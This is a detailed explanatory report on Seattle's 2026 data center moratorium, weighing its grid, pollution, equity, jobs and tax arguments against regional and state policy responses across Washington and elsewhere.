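Grant County, in central Washington, had enough hydropower for itself and sold the surplus cheaply until data centers used it up. Data centers now use 37% of the county's energy, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers*. ProPublica reported that the county was heading for a choice between violating the state's clean energy law and risking blackouts. Seattle is far from facing that choice, but the five original proposals would have moved it closer.

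Some activists also blame data centers for "enabled emissions," the pollution that results when oil and gas companies use AI to extract more fuel. This could be a serious problem, but Seattle's building rules would have little effect on it because those companies can rent computing almost anywhere.

### Who would live near them

Rebecca Young objects to treating South Seattle and Tukwila as "sacrifice zones." She assumes that both areas already have more pollution than the rest of the city and that developers are likely to choose them for data centers.

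South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* (2026) reports that the South End has worse air pollution than other areas and that South Park, a neighborhood on the Duwamish River, has less than half the city's average tree cover. In 2013, Just Health Action and the Duwamish River Cleanup Coalition found that life expectancy in South Park and neighboring Georgetown was up to 13 years shorter than in Laurelhurst, a wealthy area in north Seattle. That figure is old, and poverty and access to healthcare contribute to the gap along with pollution. The gap still matters when deciding where to build data centers, because the same dose of diesel exhaust can do more harm to people who already have asthma or heart disease.

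The South Seattle Emerald counted 18 data centers in one Tukwila industrial park near a residential neighborhood, and 17 of them report a combined maximum of 80 to 113 MW. They probably use much less than that, but operators tend to size backup generators for the maximum. At Oregon's average generator size, the park would need at least 32 to 45 generators. Regulators who assess one new project at a time can underestimate the pollution from a cluster like this unless they include exhaust from neighboring data centers in the background level.

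The pattern is different in Seattle, where the existing smaller data centers are all downtown, according to the city's ordinance. One of the two large pending projects would also be downtown, and the other would be in SoDo, just north of the Duwamish neighborhoods.

A July 2026 report by Front and Centered, a Washington environmental justice group, matched 81 data centers across the state with Washington's map of environmental health disparities. The map combines pollution with factors such as poverty and race. Nearly half of the data centers were in census tracts that scored 7 or higher out of 10, and more than half were in the tracts with the highest proportions of people of color, Inside Climate News reported.

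The health result is weaker than it sounds. The map ranks tracts in ten groups of about equal size, so 40% of all tracts score 7 or higher. If the 81 data centers were scattered at random, about 32 would be in those tracts, and "nearly half" is perhaps seven more than that. Data centers also cluster, so a single industrial park like Tukwila's could account for the whole difference. The finding on race may be stronger, depending on how many tracts count as having the "highest" proportions. Neither result shows that data centers caused the poor health in these places, since developers look for industrial land and power lines, which were often there before the data centers.

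City Light's terms apply in Tukwila, but they cover electricity, not noise or diesel exhaust. As of July, Tukwila had no data center legislation of its own.

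## What is the case against the restrictions?

Critics of the moratorium mostly accept that a large data center can strain the grid and bother its neighbors. They argue that ordinary rules could prevent these problems, and that a freeze deprives Seattle of jobs, tax revenue and its standing as a technology center. The fullest local version of this argument is the August opinion article in The Seattle Times, which the University of Washington's political science department republished. The department's page lists no author, only Joe Ferguson, who submitted the web post.

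### Is the freeze only symbolic?

The author calls the council's concerns legitimate but thinks each has a better remedy: electricity rates that cover the full cost of service, water standards, and siting and noise rules. The council could also have ordered its impact studies without stopping any applications.

The case against the moratorium is most convincing for electricity bills, because City Light's July rate policy applies with or without a moratorium, and the council had adopted that policy before the article appeared. The case is less convincing for siting and noise. Without a moratorium, developers could vest their projects under the old rules while the city was studying new ones, and Digital Realty's May filing shows that the risk was real.

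Joe Nguyen, who heads the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, told Axios (2026) that the city's policies were "more symbolic than they are functional," since projects could move elsewhere. Platformonomics' *You Can’t Blame Data Centers in Seattle for Our Skyrocketing Electricity Prices* (2026), a commentary that GeekWire also ran, calls the idea of a moratorium "performative," arguing that Seattle's land and electricity already cost too much for large data centers to be competitive there.

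If that is right, the freeze prevents little harm but also loses the city few jobs and little tax revenue, which weakens the warnings about those losses. But Equinix and Prologis were still interested in 249 MW after City Light sent out its cost estimates, so some developers evidently thought Seattle might be worth the price.

### Would schools and clinics run short of computing?

A writer in The Seattle Times argues that distance from data centers causes delays, which make real-time tools such as a clinic's diagnostic assistant work less well. When computing is scarce, wealthier people pay for premium AI subscriptions, while schools and clinics that rely on free tools have to wait. The writer concludes that the freeze will affect Seattle's poorest residents most.

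The delay is easy to estimate. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so:

minimum round-trip delay in milliseconds = 2 × distance in km ÷ 200

Quincy, the central Washington town with a large cluster of data centers, is about 190 km from Seattle, which adds a delay of about 2 milliseconds. Northern Virginia is about 3,700 km away, which adds 37 milliseconds. Actual delays are longer because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds time, but even double the Virginia figure would be under a tenth of a second. A chatbot often takes longer than that to start answering, so a student using an AI tutor would be unlikely to notice the delay.

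The freeze would also barely make computing scarcer. AI companies serve Seattle from data centers in many places, so what residents pay for computing depends on the total supply, not on how much of it is in the city. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) puts the demand of a single campus run by a large cloud or AI company at 100–500 MW. The five original Seattle proposals total 369 MW, so blocking all of them would be like canceling one such campus in a country with more than 1,200 large data centers.

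The argument that restrictions would make AI too expensive for schools is stronger against many moratoriums together than against Seattle's alone. Bahar and Wright report in *New evidence on data center employment effects* that more than 100 communities have enacted moratoriums. If these caused a national shortage of data center capacity, AI companies could raise prices or restrict their free versions, and schools with small budgets would struggle to pay. But Seattle's schools would face the same prices as schools elsewhere, whether or not the city had a moratorium. The city's teachers' union supported the moratorium.

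The author also points out that rural data center projects often bring new fiber-optic cables, such as the 165-mile route Meta built across Indiana. That is a good reason for a rural county to want a data center, but Seattle's freeze doesn't prevent companies from building one there.

### Would data centers pay for better energy storage?

AI workloads rise and fall sharply, which strains conventional batteries. The author expects this to push operators toward flow batteries, compressed air and other ways of storing energy for long periods. Once data centers have proved the technology, utilities could use it to store wind and solar power.

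Early buyers can make a technology cheaper for everyone, as they did with solar panels. But smoothing jumps in demand that last seconds is a different job from storing a windy night's power for the next day. Flow batteries could do both, while compressed-air plants usually take minutes to start and are better suited to the longer job. A data center could therefore smooth its own demand without doing much for a grid that needs power through several calm days.

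Demand from data centers doesn't guarantee investment in clean energy. A draft from the Washington Data Center Workgroup (2025) would have required data centers to supply a percentage of their own clean power to qualify for a state tax break. The group dropped that condition from its final recommendations, according to OPB's *Should Washington's data centers generate their own clean energy* (2025).

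City Light's curtailment requirement may do more to encourage storage, because data centers can use batteries to cut their grid use at peak times. The storage benefit therefore depends partly on the kind of rules the industry often resists.

### Could Seattle repeat Quincy's success?

Quincy is the author's best example of how data centers can benefit a community. The ten largest taxpayers in surrounding Grant County, seven of them data centers, paid $54 million in 2025, nearly 1,300% more than when the first data centers arrived. Quincy has built a new high school, a hospital and a fire station. Over the past decade, its poverty rate has fallen by about half, and residents' property tax rates have fallen by about 70%.

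Those are large gains for a town of roughly 8,000 people. Seattle has about 100 times as many, so the same revenue would make much less difference to each resident. At an illustrative property tax rate of 1%, the $220 million data center planned for First Avenue South would owe $2.2 million a year, or less than $3 per Seattle resident, and the city would share that with the county, schools and the state. The servers would add to the taxable value, but they lose value quickly.

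Taxes on electricity could bring in more. A 50 MW data center running at full power would contribute about $4.5 million a year through the city and state taxes on City Light's revenue at the ordinary 2026 price, and more under the new rates. The author doesn't mention this revenue, though it is probably a better argument for data centers in Seattle than Quincy's experience is.

The author also cites a Brookings analysis based on Bahar and Wright's research on 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. They compared each county with a weighted mix of other counties whose earlier job growth had been similar. After six years, private employment was 4% to 5% higher than in the comparison group, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county.

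Bahar and Wright have since revised these results. They expanded the data to about 1,500 facilities and compared places that got a data center with places where developers announced one and then canceled it. This comparison is fairer because developers had chosen both kinds of places.

The revised results are much weaker. Employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications over the first decade, but from such a small base that a typical county gained only about 100–200 jobs. That total isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which covered all private employment. The Seattle Times author had cited wage gains of 3% to 4%, but in the revised results wages didn't change and home prices rose by 2% to 5%. It is unclear whether the revision was available when the article appeared in August.

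Other research is more favorable to data centers. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* describes work by Yue and Zeng, who found that a new data center raised a county's employment by about 3.5% and wages by 5%, with most of the benefits going to metropolitan areas. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* also reports gains in both, using historical access to fiber-optic routes to separate the effect of data centers from other local advantages. But the economist Michael Hicks found that data centers had no measurable effect on total employment in Texas.

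These percentages don't transfer well to Seattle. King County has well over a million jobs, so a 3.5% increase would mean more than 35,000 new ones, which is implausible for a single data center. Equinix and Digital Realty run co-location data centers, which Bahar and Wright found bring smaller local benefits because the tenants may have no staff nearby.

### How many jobs would a data center create?

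A campus that draws 100–500 MW typically employs 50–200 people on site, according to Bahar and Wright. If staffing rises with size, that is about 0.4 to 0.5 permanent jobs per MW.

Construction employs more people for a shorter time. An example in Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, a magazine version of their work, is a Meta campus in Nebraska with more than 1,300 construction jobs at its peak and more than 300 permanent jobs. Applying that ratio of about 4.3 to 1 gives a rough estimate for Seattle:

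| Project | Permanent jobs | Construction jobs at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Per MW | 0.4–0.5 | 1.7–2.2 |
| One 50 MW data center | 20–25 | 90–110 |
| The three proposals left on 30 April (249 MW) | 100–125 | 430–540 |
| All five original proposals (369 MW) | 150–185 | 640–800 |

Smaller data centers may need more staff per MW, because even a small one needs security guards and technicians around the clock.

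Neil Patel, a Georgetown Business Association board member, told the council in May that data centers "do not actually create jobs." Patel said a well-designed one can run with remote maintenance or a visiting team, so a property that becomes a data center stops creating jobs, Sundberg reported. Patel exaggerates, but is right to consider what else could use the land. A 50 MW data center might employ about as many people as a restaurant while occupying a building that could house several businesses.

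The construction jobs matter more to electricians and pipefitters, who can make a career of a steady series of projects without any one building employing them permanently.

It is unclear where Seattle's building trades unions stand on the freeze, but the Data Center Coalition has made the case for their members' jobs. *Washington state sets its sights on data centers* (Santos, 2026) reports that Khara Boender, a representative of the coalition, warned in November that Washington could lose investments that employ "tens of thousands of skilled trades people" if it ended a state tax break. That figure is for the whole state, and the Seattle proposals would account for only a small part of it.

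### Where does the $1.8 billion in taxes come from?

Josh Levi, the coalition's president, claimed that data centers generated $1.8 billion in state and local tax revenue in Washington in 2023. MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, found the same total in the state workgroup's preliminary report. That total includes direct and indirect revenue, minus more than $118 million in tax exemptions.

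The figure probably comes from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), a study that the coalition commissioned. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, classifies an earlier PwC study as an input-output analysis. This kind of analysis generally works as follows:

1. Researchers estimate the industry's own jobs, wages and spending.
2. They use a model of the economy to estimate how much business this brings to suppliers, which gives the indirect contribution.
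3. They add the effects of workers spending their wages, known as the induced contribution.
4. They estimate the taxes that result from all this activity.

The total is the tax revenue connected to data centers, and the state would still collect some of it without them. If one closed, some of its electricians and suppliers would find other work and continue to pay taxes.

Most of the $1.8 billion evidently comes from sources other than large property tax bills. Grant County has one of the state's main data center clusters, yet the $54 million from its ten largest taxpayers equals only 3% of the total. It is unclear whether anyone has estimated that total independently of the industry. The cost of the tax breaks is also disputed. Sundberg noted that Front and Centered found almost $200 million in tax breaks reported for 2025, far more than the about $75 million a year that the state expects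 to save by ending two exemptions.

The job figures behind such totals can also vary widely. The workgroup counted 8,990 direct jobs in Washington in 2023, while PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) counted 38,550 for the same year, plus 70,000 indirect and induced jobs. The higher number may include cloud computing staff who work in ordinary offices. Washington has many of them because of Amazon and Microsoft, but their jobs don't depend on a data center in Seattle.

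### Would Seattle fall behind in AI?

On 26 October, former governor Chris Gregoire, several business leaders and a policy adviser to Governor Bob Ferguson argued at the opening event of Seattle AI Week that Washington needs to do more to stay competitive in AI. *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week* (Bishop, 2026) reports that climate activists from Troublemakers interrupted the opening panel several times to object to the push for more data centers.

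Gregoire, who now leads the business group Challenge Seattle, had already warned a regional assembly in 2026 that "our luck has run out." Job growth in the Puget Sound region had stagnated for three years, according to a presentation at that meeting covered by The Center Square. The concern about data center restrictions is partly about how companies would interpret them. Nguyen feared that companies would see "another attack on the technology industry."

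Another economic argument is that restrictions could slow the growth of related technology businesses. Washington State Department of Commerce's *State of the Data Center Industry* (2018) found that data centers create few direct jobs but that a strong cluster encourages this growth. However, Seattle became a center of cloud computing while Amazon and Microsoft put their large data centers elsewhere. Engineers can design and manage a data center without working near it. Nscale, a data center company, has based its president of AI infrastructure in the Seattle area, according to GeekWire.

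Axios' *Seattle has 6 big AI advantages but needs a strategy* (2026) lists talent, major cloud companies and low-cost clean energy among the region's strengths. Large data centers would use some of that energy, leaving less for other employers. The freeze might still discourage a company that sees it as a sign of what the city will do next, but it is too early to measure that effect.

Washington had this debate when Gregoire was governor. A Microsoft lobbyist called the state "no longer competitive" for data centers, and the state's revenue director promised that tax relief would bring research and development jobs throughout Washington, ProPublica reported. Microsoft cited local tax laws when it announced in 2009 that it was moving its Azure servers out of state, according to Raw Story's *How a tax break for data centers snowballed*. That shows companies may follow through on threats to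 move servers, but Microsoft kept its headquarters and much of its engineering workforce in the region.

### Do hospitals and emergency services need data centers nearby?

The Seattle Times article points out that hospital records, 911 dispatch systems and the city government all depend on data centers. Using one in Quincy would add only a tiny delay, so speed is a weak reason to keep these systems in Seattle. Reliability is a better reason, because a hospital might still be able to reach servers a few blocks away if an earthquake cut the long-distance fiber cables. But the same earthquake could damage those servers, so hospitals also need copies of their data farther away.

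Neither purpose is likely to require a new data center above the moratorium's threshold. If a rack of ordinary servers draws 10 kW, and cooling and other equipment add 30%, a 19 MW data center could run about 1,460 racks, far more than a hospital would normally need for its records.

The moratorium's exemptions and the two large pending projects leave room for growth, so essential services are unlikely to run short of data center space during the freeze. A shortage would become more plausible if the city made the limit permanent and companies running AI filled the remaining space, forcing hospitals to compete with them for it.

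## Can one city's limits work on a regional grid?

Seattle's freeze keeps a large data center's noise, heat and diesel exhaust out of the city, but it can't stop a company from building a few miles away and drawing on the same regional power supply. If that happens, Seattle avoids most of the burden, but greenhouse gas emissions hardly change. So far there is no good evidence that any project has left Seattle for a neighboring town because of the freeze. Several nearby cities have adopted their own limits anyway, and the Washington legislature will consider statewide rules in January.

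### What crosses the city limits

Utilities in the Northwest trade electricity over shared transmission lines, and many, including City Light, buy power from Bonneville. Suppose a 100 MW data center goes to Federal Way, about 20 miles south of Seattle, instead of SoDo. Puget Sound Energy, the private utility there, has to find the extra power. It may buy some on the wholesale market, where City Light also buys in dry years, and the added demand pushes up the price for both.

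The effect on Seattle's bills would probably be small. If the wholesale price rose by 0.1 cents per kWh in a year when City Light had to buy 1 billion kWh, its customers would pay $1 million more. In the earlier example, a data center of the same size inside the city, paying the same price as everyone else, cost other customers $32 million a year. In a wet year City Light has surplus power to sell, so a higher market price would earn it money. Federal law also generally prevents utilities from using Bonneville's lowest-priced power, the cheapest electricity in the region, for a new customer of 10 MW or more.

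Emissions depend much less on where a data center is built. The gas plants that supply it emit as much carbon dioxide whether it is in Federal Way or Seattle. Moving it out of Seattle could even increase emissions if the new utility doesn't make data centers wait for power, or if the developer runs its own gas turbines.

The moratorium could also push projects toward people its supporters want to protect. A Seattle-only ban, for instance, would make Tukwila more attractive to developers.

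### Have projects moved after local freezes?

Two of the four companies interested in Seattle dropped out before the council voted, and neither is known to have taken its project elsewhere. It is also unclear what Equinix and Prologis have done with their plans since June.

The national figures are inconclusive too. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026), Engelfried cites Data Center Watch research that found local opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion in projects in 2025. That total includes projects that were only delayed, and a project defeated in one town may go ahead in another. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine tells developers that "contingency locations are a must," which suggests that companies plan for relocation but doesn't show how often they relocate.

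Even with better data, it would be hard to show that a moratorium caused a company to move a project. Developers compare sites, so a company that drops Seattle and builds in Quincy may have preferred Quincy all along. A convincing case would be a company that withdrew from one city because of a moratorium and soon afterward applied to build a similar data center nearby.

Amazon's plan for a $4.8 billion data center in Walla Walla, in southeastern Washington, isn't such a case, because Amazon wasn't among the companies known to be interested in Seattle.

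A one-year freeze seems unlikely to drive many developers elsewhere. City Light doesn't expect large additions to its power supply until about 2029, so a developer who wants to be in Seattle loses little by waiting until 2027. Co-location companies also benefit from being near their customers and the network connections downtown. Companies that train AI models can more easily build elsewhere, and a permanent ban would give every developer more reason to leave.

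### What neighboring cities have done

By early July, several cities along the same corridor had restricted data centers:

| Place | Action | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Moratorium, in force 11 June 2026 | 365 days, above 20 MVA |
| Burien | Moratorium, adopted by 8 July | Length and size limit unclear |
| Federal Way | Moratorium, adopted 7 July | 12 months |
| Tacoma | Zoning interpretation, announced 8 July | No permits for stand-alone data centers |
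| Tukwila | None as of July | City Light's terms for large data centers apply in its service area |

According to Josie (2026), in *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers*, council president Susan Honda said the city had received no applications or expressions of interest from data center developers. Residents feared that a warehouse planned for the site of the Wild Waves amusement park would become a data center. The plans were for a building of about a million square feet with loading docks along two sides, which suggests an ordinary warehouse. Honda said Jeff Stock had answered "Absolutely not" when council members asked him about the property.

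Honda added the moratorium to the agenda at the start of the meeting, and the council passed it unanimously that night. The quick vote left developers no time to file under the old rules, unlike Seattle's early announcement. It also gave residents almost no notice, though the city still had to hold a hearing afterward. City staff will use the year to study data centers and recommend rules for them, because Federal Way's code has none.

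Tacoma instead relied on its existing zoning code, which lists the uses allowed in each area and leaves the planning director to decide how to treat unlisted uses. In July, the planning department interpreted the code as not allowing stand-alone data centers. Council members Palmer and Diaz (2026) welcomed the decision in *Statement from At-Large Council Member Latasha Palmer* but left open the possibility that large data centers could benefit cities.

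Tacoma's limit may be stricter than Seattle's. The council members described it without any size threshold, so it could block a 15 MW building that Seattle would allow. It also doesn't have to expire after a year. But it depends on how the city reads its code, so a developer could challenge that reading, or the city could change the code. The word "stand-alone" could also allow a data center that supports another business on the same site.

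Tukwila is the most obvious gap. It borders Seattle, already has at least 18 data centers and was the site of one of the proposals that remained in May. Tukwila could adopt an emergency moratorium as quickly as Federal Way did, but projects that had already vested could still go ahead. The remaining gap is the unincorporated areas, where King County controls zoning. It is unclear whether the county has restricted data centers there.

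### Was Seattle first, or the largest?

Denver adopted a moratorium before Seattle did, so Seattle was not the first major American city to have one. Engelfried claimed in June that Seattle had become the largest. That was plausible then, since Seattle has roughly 780,000 residents and Denver about 730,000, but a larger city could have adopted one since.

Both cities joined a movement that was already large. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine cited a count of more than 54 local moratoriums, along with moratorium bills in at least 12 states. Later research counted more than 100 communities. Santos reported that voters in dozens of communities approved new limits in the November elections.

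Some places chose permanent rules without a freeze. Anchorage, Alaska, restricts data centers to commercial and industrial zones and requires developers to show that the utility has enough capacity. It also sets standards for noise and for screening the buildings from view. Seattle could end up with similar rules.

Statewide moratoriums have been harder to pass. Maine's legislature approved the first one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April because it had no exception for a $550 million project in Jay, a former mill town. She did sign a law that removed data centers from the state's business development tax incentives.

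### What became of New York's moratorium?

New York Governor Kathy Hochul has put a statewide pause in place, but it is narrower than the one lawmakers passed. In early June, the legislature approved a one-year moratorium on state environmental approvals for data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Hochul had until December to sign or veto it, according to WinBuzzer's *New York Lawmakers Pass Roadblock For New Data Centers* (2026).

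Hochul instead signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order pauses discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency for data centers able to use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until the state completes an environmental impact statement on the whole industry. Hochul expects the statement to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

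The order's higher threshold exempts medium-sized projects. A 30 MW data center would have had to wait under the bill but not the order, while the Seattle proposals, which City Light put at 54 to 120 MW each, were above both thresholds. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and developers whose state applications were already complete. Local governments can still issue their own permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. A project can therefore continue through local review while it waits for the state.

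Hughes reported in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026) that the bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September. It is unclear whether she has since signed or vetoed it. New York's order shows that a state can quickly close gaps between its cities' limits, but developers can still build in Pennsylvania or New Jersey instead.

### Why did Washington's bill fail?

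Washington came close to regulating data centers before Seattle's dispute began. House Bill 2515, sponsored by Representative Beth Doglio of Olympia, would have required data centers to pay their own grid costs, prepare to cut their electricity use when the grid was under strain, and publish sustainability reports. A project that moved from Seattle to Tukwila or Quincy would have faced the same rules.

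The bill failed to pass the Senate in March after intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft, Sundberg wrote. The Data Center Coalition argued that the rules would make Washington less competitive. A lack of time probably contributed too, because legislative sessions last only 60 days in even-numbered years.

The industry also suffered a loss in that session, when lawmakers ended the sales tax exemption for replacing or refurbishing servers in existing data centers, effective 1 July. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill around the end of March (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). The bill likely passed partly because it would raise money. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Steps toward a fairer tax system* described a $2.3 billion budget gap and proposed closing the exemption to help fill it. House Bill 2515 offered no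 comparable revenue.

### The October day of action

Activists then turned to the next session. On Sunday 4 October, more than 400 people at 19 locations demanded a statewide moratorium, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Amazon’s Walla Walla data center plan sparks tension between protesters, local officials* (2026). Washington AI Resistance and its allies had announced more than 20 events, including ones in Tacoma, Spokane, Wenatchee and Moses Lake.

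The protests were small, but they took place even in towns where companies build large data centers. About 40 people marched in Walla Walla, where critics of Amazon's project want the county to require an environmental impact statement. County officials consider the project a good fit for its industrial zone.

### What Governor Ferguson proposed

On 30 November, Ferguson announced that he wanted Washington to adopt the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country. Washington Governor's Office's *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (2026) and Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, describe these main elements:

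- Developers would pay for the power they use, without raising costs for existing customers.
- Data centers would have to meet strict water standards.
- They would contribute to the state's clean energy goals.
- Operators would publish their water and energy use, and state and local agencies could no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data center projects.
- The state would end its last tax exemption for new data centers.

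Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt plan to sponsor the regulations, but they haven't finished the bill. Doglio told Santos that it would go further than House Bill 2515, particularly on reporting and transparency.

The cost rule could matter most outside City Light's territory, because the utility already has its own rate policy. How much the rule protects customers will depend on its details. A New Jersey bill pending in May, for example, would require data centers above 100 MW to cover at least 85% of the cost of serving them for ten years. Other customers could pay up to 15% during that period, and possibly more afterward. Ferguson's promise that existing customers will pay nothing extra is stricter, but applying it still requires deciding which costs a data center caused.

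The ban on nondisclosure agreements would have prevented the agreements City Light used to keep the companies' names and sites secret at the start of Seattle's dispute. But under a ban, developers may wait longer to tell a utility about their plans, leaving it less time to prepare.

Disclosure would also help settle arguments about water and emissions that now rely on companies' own claims. The governor's data center workgroup proposed in an October 2025 draft that data centers report their total and peak daily water use each year (Washington State Department of Revenue, 2025).

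Ferguson told Santos that the rules would pass this time, saying, "It's getting done this year." He has some grounds for confidence, because public opposition has grown, companies are taking part in the discussions, according to Ferguson, and the 2027 session runs from 11 January to late April, much longer than the last one. But lawmakers have not yet seen a final bill, and the coalition is already fighting the tax change.

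### How much are the tax breaks worth?

Washington created its sales tax exemptions for data centers in rural counties in 2010 and extended them to King, Pierce and Snohomish counties twelve years later. The published figures don't fit together easily:

| Tax break | Value |
|---|---|
| Replacement equipment, ended 1 July 2026 | $50–60 million a year |
| New data centers, which Ferguson wants to end | More than $25 million a year |
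| All tax breaks that Front and Centered found reported for 2025 | Almost $200 million |

The first two total about $75 million to $85 million, leaving a gap of at least about $110 million. The governor's office didn't answer when Sundberg's publication, The Urbanist, asked about it.

Local taxes could explain part of the difference. The state sales tax is 6.5%, and cities and counties add their own. If the $200 million includes local taxes and the combined rate averaged 8.5%, the state's share would be about $153 million. That would still leave about $70 million to $80 million a year unexplained.

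The rest may come from comparing one year's actual purchases with a forecast. Companies may have bought unusually large amounts of equipment in 2025, or the state may expect some of them to buy less in Washington once they have to pay the tax. Data centers that already qualify might also keep the exemption after it closes to new ones, in which case ending it would save less than it costs now.

The $25 million estimate looks low if developers carry out their plans. At a 6.5% tax rate, it corresponds to only about $385 million of taxable purchases a year. If Amazon spent half of its $4.8 billion Walla Walla budget on exempt equipment over five years, the exemption would save that project alone about $31 million a year. The state may expect few such projects to go ahead, or expect them to qualify before the exemption ends.

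The tax break can influence where companies build. It saves them $65 million in state tax on every $1 billion they spend on servers, while a 50 MW data center running at full power would pay City Light about $46 million for a year's electricity at ordinary 2026 prices. Robinson reports that about 40 other states offer similar exemptions. Oregon has no sales tax, and its data centers draw on the same regional grid.

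That makes the industry's warning about lost investment plausible. Senator Drew MacEwen, a Republican from Shelton, called the plan "one more flashy neon sign" telling businesses they aren't welcome. But Washington doesn't need to match every other state's offer if a data center uses scarce power and employs few people. A year earlier, though, the governor's own workgroup had proposed in a draft to extend the exemption to every county, with new clean energy requirements.

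### The demand for a three-year moratorium

Many of the groups that want regulation think Ferguson's plan is too weak. KIRO 7's *Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reported on 11 November that Front and Centered wanted a three-year statewide freeze and planned to work with lawmakers on a bill for the 2027 session. Jamie Hearn of Front and Centered said that air pollution and water shortages add to harms that affected communities already face. The environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper had asked for the same freeze in October, in McNealy's *Take Action* (2026).

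A coalition of more than 100 organizations also wants a complete pause, Ford reported in *More regulation, end tax breaks* (2026). The coalition called the governor's proposals "long overdue" but said they fell "far short" of its demands. Front and Centered helped sponsor the rally where Ferguson announced his plan, but its political manager, Guillermo Rogel Jr., wants a moratorium as well as regulations.

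Under Ferguson's plan, a company could still move from Seattle to another Washington city, but it would have to pay its costs and publish its water and energy use there too. A statewide moratorium would close off those cities for three years, leaving Oregon and Idaho as the nearest alternatives on the regional grid. It would also block projects in towns that want the tax revenue, as Quincy has.

A long pause could help utilities build new power supplies before more data centers arrive. But three years is a long time to write rules that the legislature has been debating since early 2026. The coalition would need to explain what the state could learn in the third year that it couldn't learn in the first.

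Timing is a problem for both proposals. Seattle's freeze is due to expire on 11 June 2027, but Washington's laws normally take effect 90 days after the session ends, which would be in late July. Unless lawmakers add an emergency clause to the bill or Seattle extends its freeze, developers could have about six weeks to file in Seattle under the old rules. Developers elsewhere in the state have had notice of a possible moratorium since at least October and can file now. It is also unclear whether the final bill will let cities keep stricter limits than the state's.

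### Could the federal government override local limits?

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes protections for workers, consumers and the environment. A nationwide pause would keep projects from moving to another state, but Davis Wright Tremaine noted that few people expected the bill to advance.

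President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a federal law to override many state AI laws, but it excluded state laws on data center infrastructure from that proposal, apart from general permitting reforms. The order is also aimed more at state laws on how AI models behave than at city decisions about where large buildings can go. Congress could still limit local zoning for data centers, but it is unclear how far any such proposal has advanced.

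## Could the council extend the freeze or ban large data centers?

The council can extend the freeze by six months at a time, and state law sets no limit on the number of extensions. It could probably also ban large data centers permanently, though a ban that included small ones would be harder to defend. So far it has adopted one of the permanent rules it planned, City Light's prices for large new data centers. The zoning rules and the community benefits framework aren't due until early 2027.

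### How an extension would work

The statute behind the moratorium, RCW 36.70A.390, is part of Washington's Growth Management Act, which governs how cities and counties plan for development. It normally limits a moratorium to six months, but allows up to a year if the city has a work plan for related studies that provides for the longer period. Without a work plan, Seattle's freeze would have expired on about 11 December 2026.

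Missing a deadline in the plan doesn't end the freeze, because neither the statute nor the ordinance sets a penalty for it. A missed deadline could still make an extension awkward, since the council would have to explain why it needed more time.

The council must hold the hearing and adopt the written findings before it can extend the freeze. The mayor also has to sign the new ordinance by about 11 May 2027 for it to take effect, after the usual 30-day wait, before the freeze expires on 11 June. That deadline would be later if the council declared another emergency. Even a short gap would let developers vest projects under the old rules.

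The council can renew the moratorium more than once. Seattle's ordinance allows renewal for "one or more six-month periods," the same wording as the statute. The council's publicity gives the wrong impression of how long the freeze could last. In its June press release, the council wrote that it could extend the moratorium "for an additional six months," and its April announcement was similar, but the ordinance is the law. Two renewals would keep the freeze in place until June 2028, and four would make it last three years, as long as the statewide moratorium that Front and Centered wants.

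### What the city has delivered

The work plan gives four city departments separate tasks and asks them to coordinate on a fifth. This is where the tasks stood in early December:

| Task | Department | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity analysis, prices and legislation | Seattle City Light | 1 July 2026 | Council adopted prices in July |
| Water analysis, prices and legislation | Seattle Public Utilities | 30 October 2026 | Unclear |
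| Zoning and development standards | Construction and Inspections | January 2027, for a council vote by March | Not yet due |
| Community benefits framework | Office of Sustainability and Environment | 1 February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Economic analysis | Several departments | No date | Unclear |

City Light had its prices ready on time, partly because it had started work on them a year before the moratorium. The work plan also called for an analysis of best practices, and it is unclear whether City Light gave the council a separate one.

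The water proposal is supposed to do for water bills what City Light's policy does for electricity bills. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that municipal systems supply 97% of the water that US data centers use, and that residents can end up paying for upgrades to those systems. Seattle Public Utilities may have sent its proposal to the council without attracting attention. If the utility hasn't sent it, the council has less to work with than it expected as the zoning vote approaches.

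For the zoning rules, the construction department has to consider how far apart data centers should be, along with design and environmental building standards. It also has to treat large data centers differently from small, medium and shared ones. The work plan doesn't list a ban, but its instruction to "avoid, minimize, or mitigate" harm is broad enough to allow one. The plan therefore permits, but doesn't require, the city to stay open to the idea that large data centers don't fit its climate goals, as the July speaker asked.

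The framework has to consider limits on noise and fossil-fuel backup power, labor standards, and outside verification of each data center's emissions, water use and energy use. Possible contributions to the neighborhood include affordable housing, daycare, tree planting and the reuse of empty commercial buildings. Unions will probably have a lot to say about the labor standards. The labor council MLK Labor noted in its *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* (2026) that data centers were generally uncontroversial before AI and that building trades members are "immensely proud" of their part in constructing digital infrastructure.

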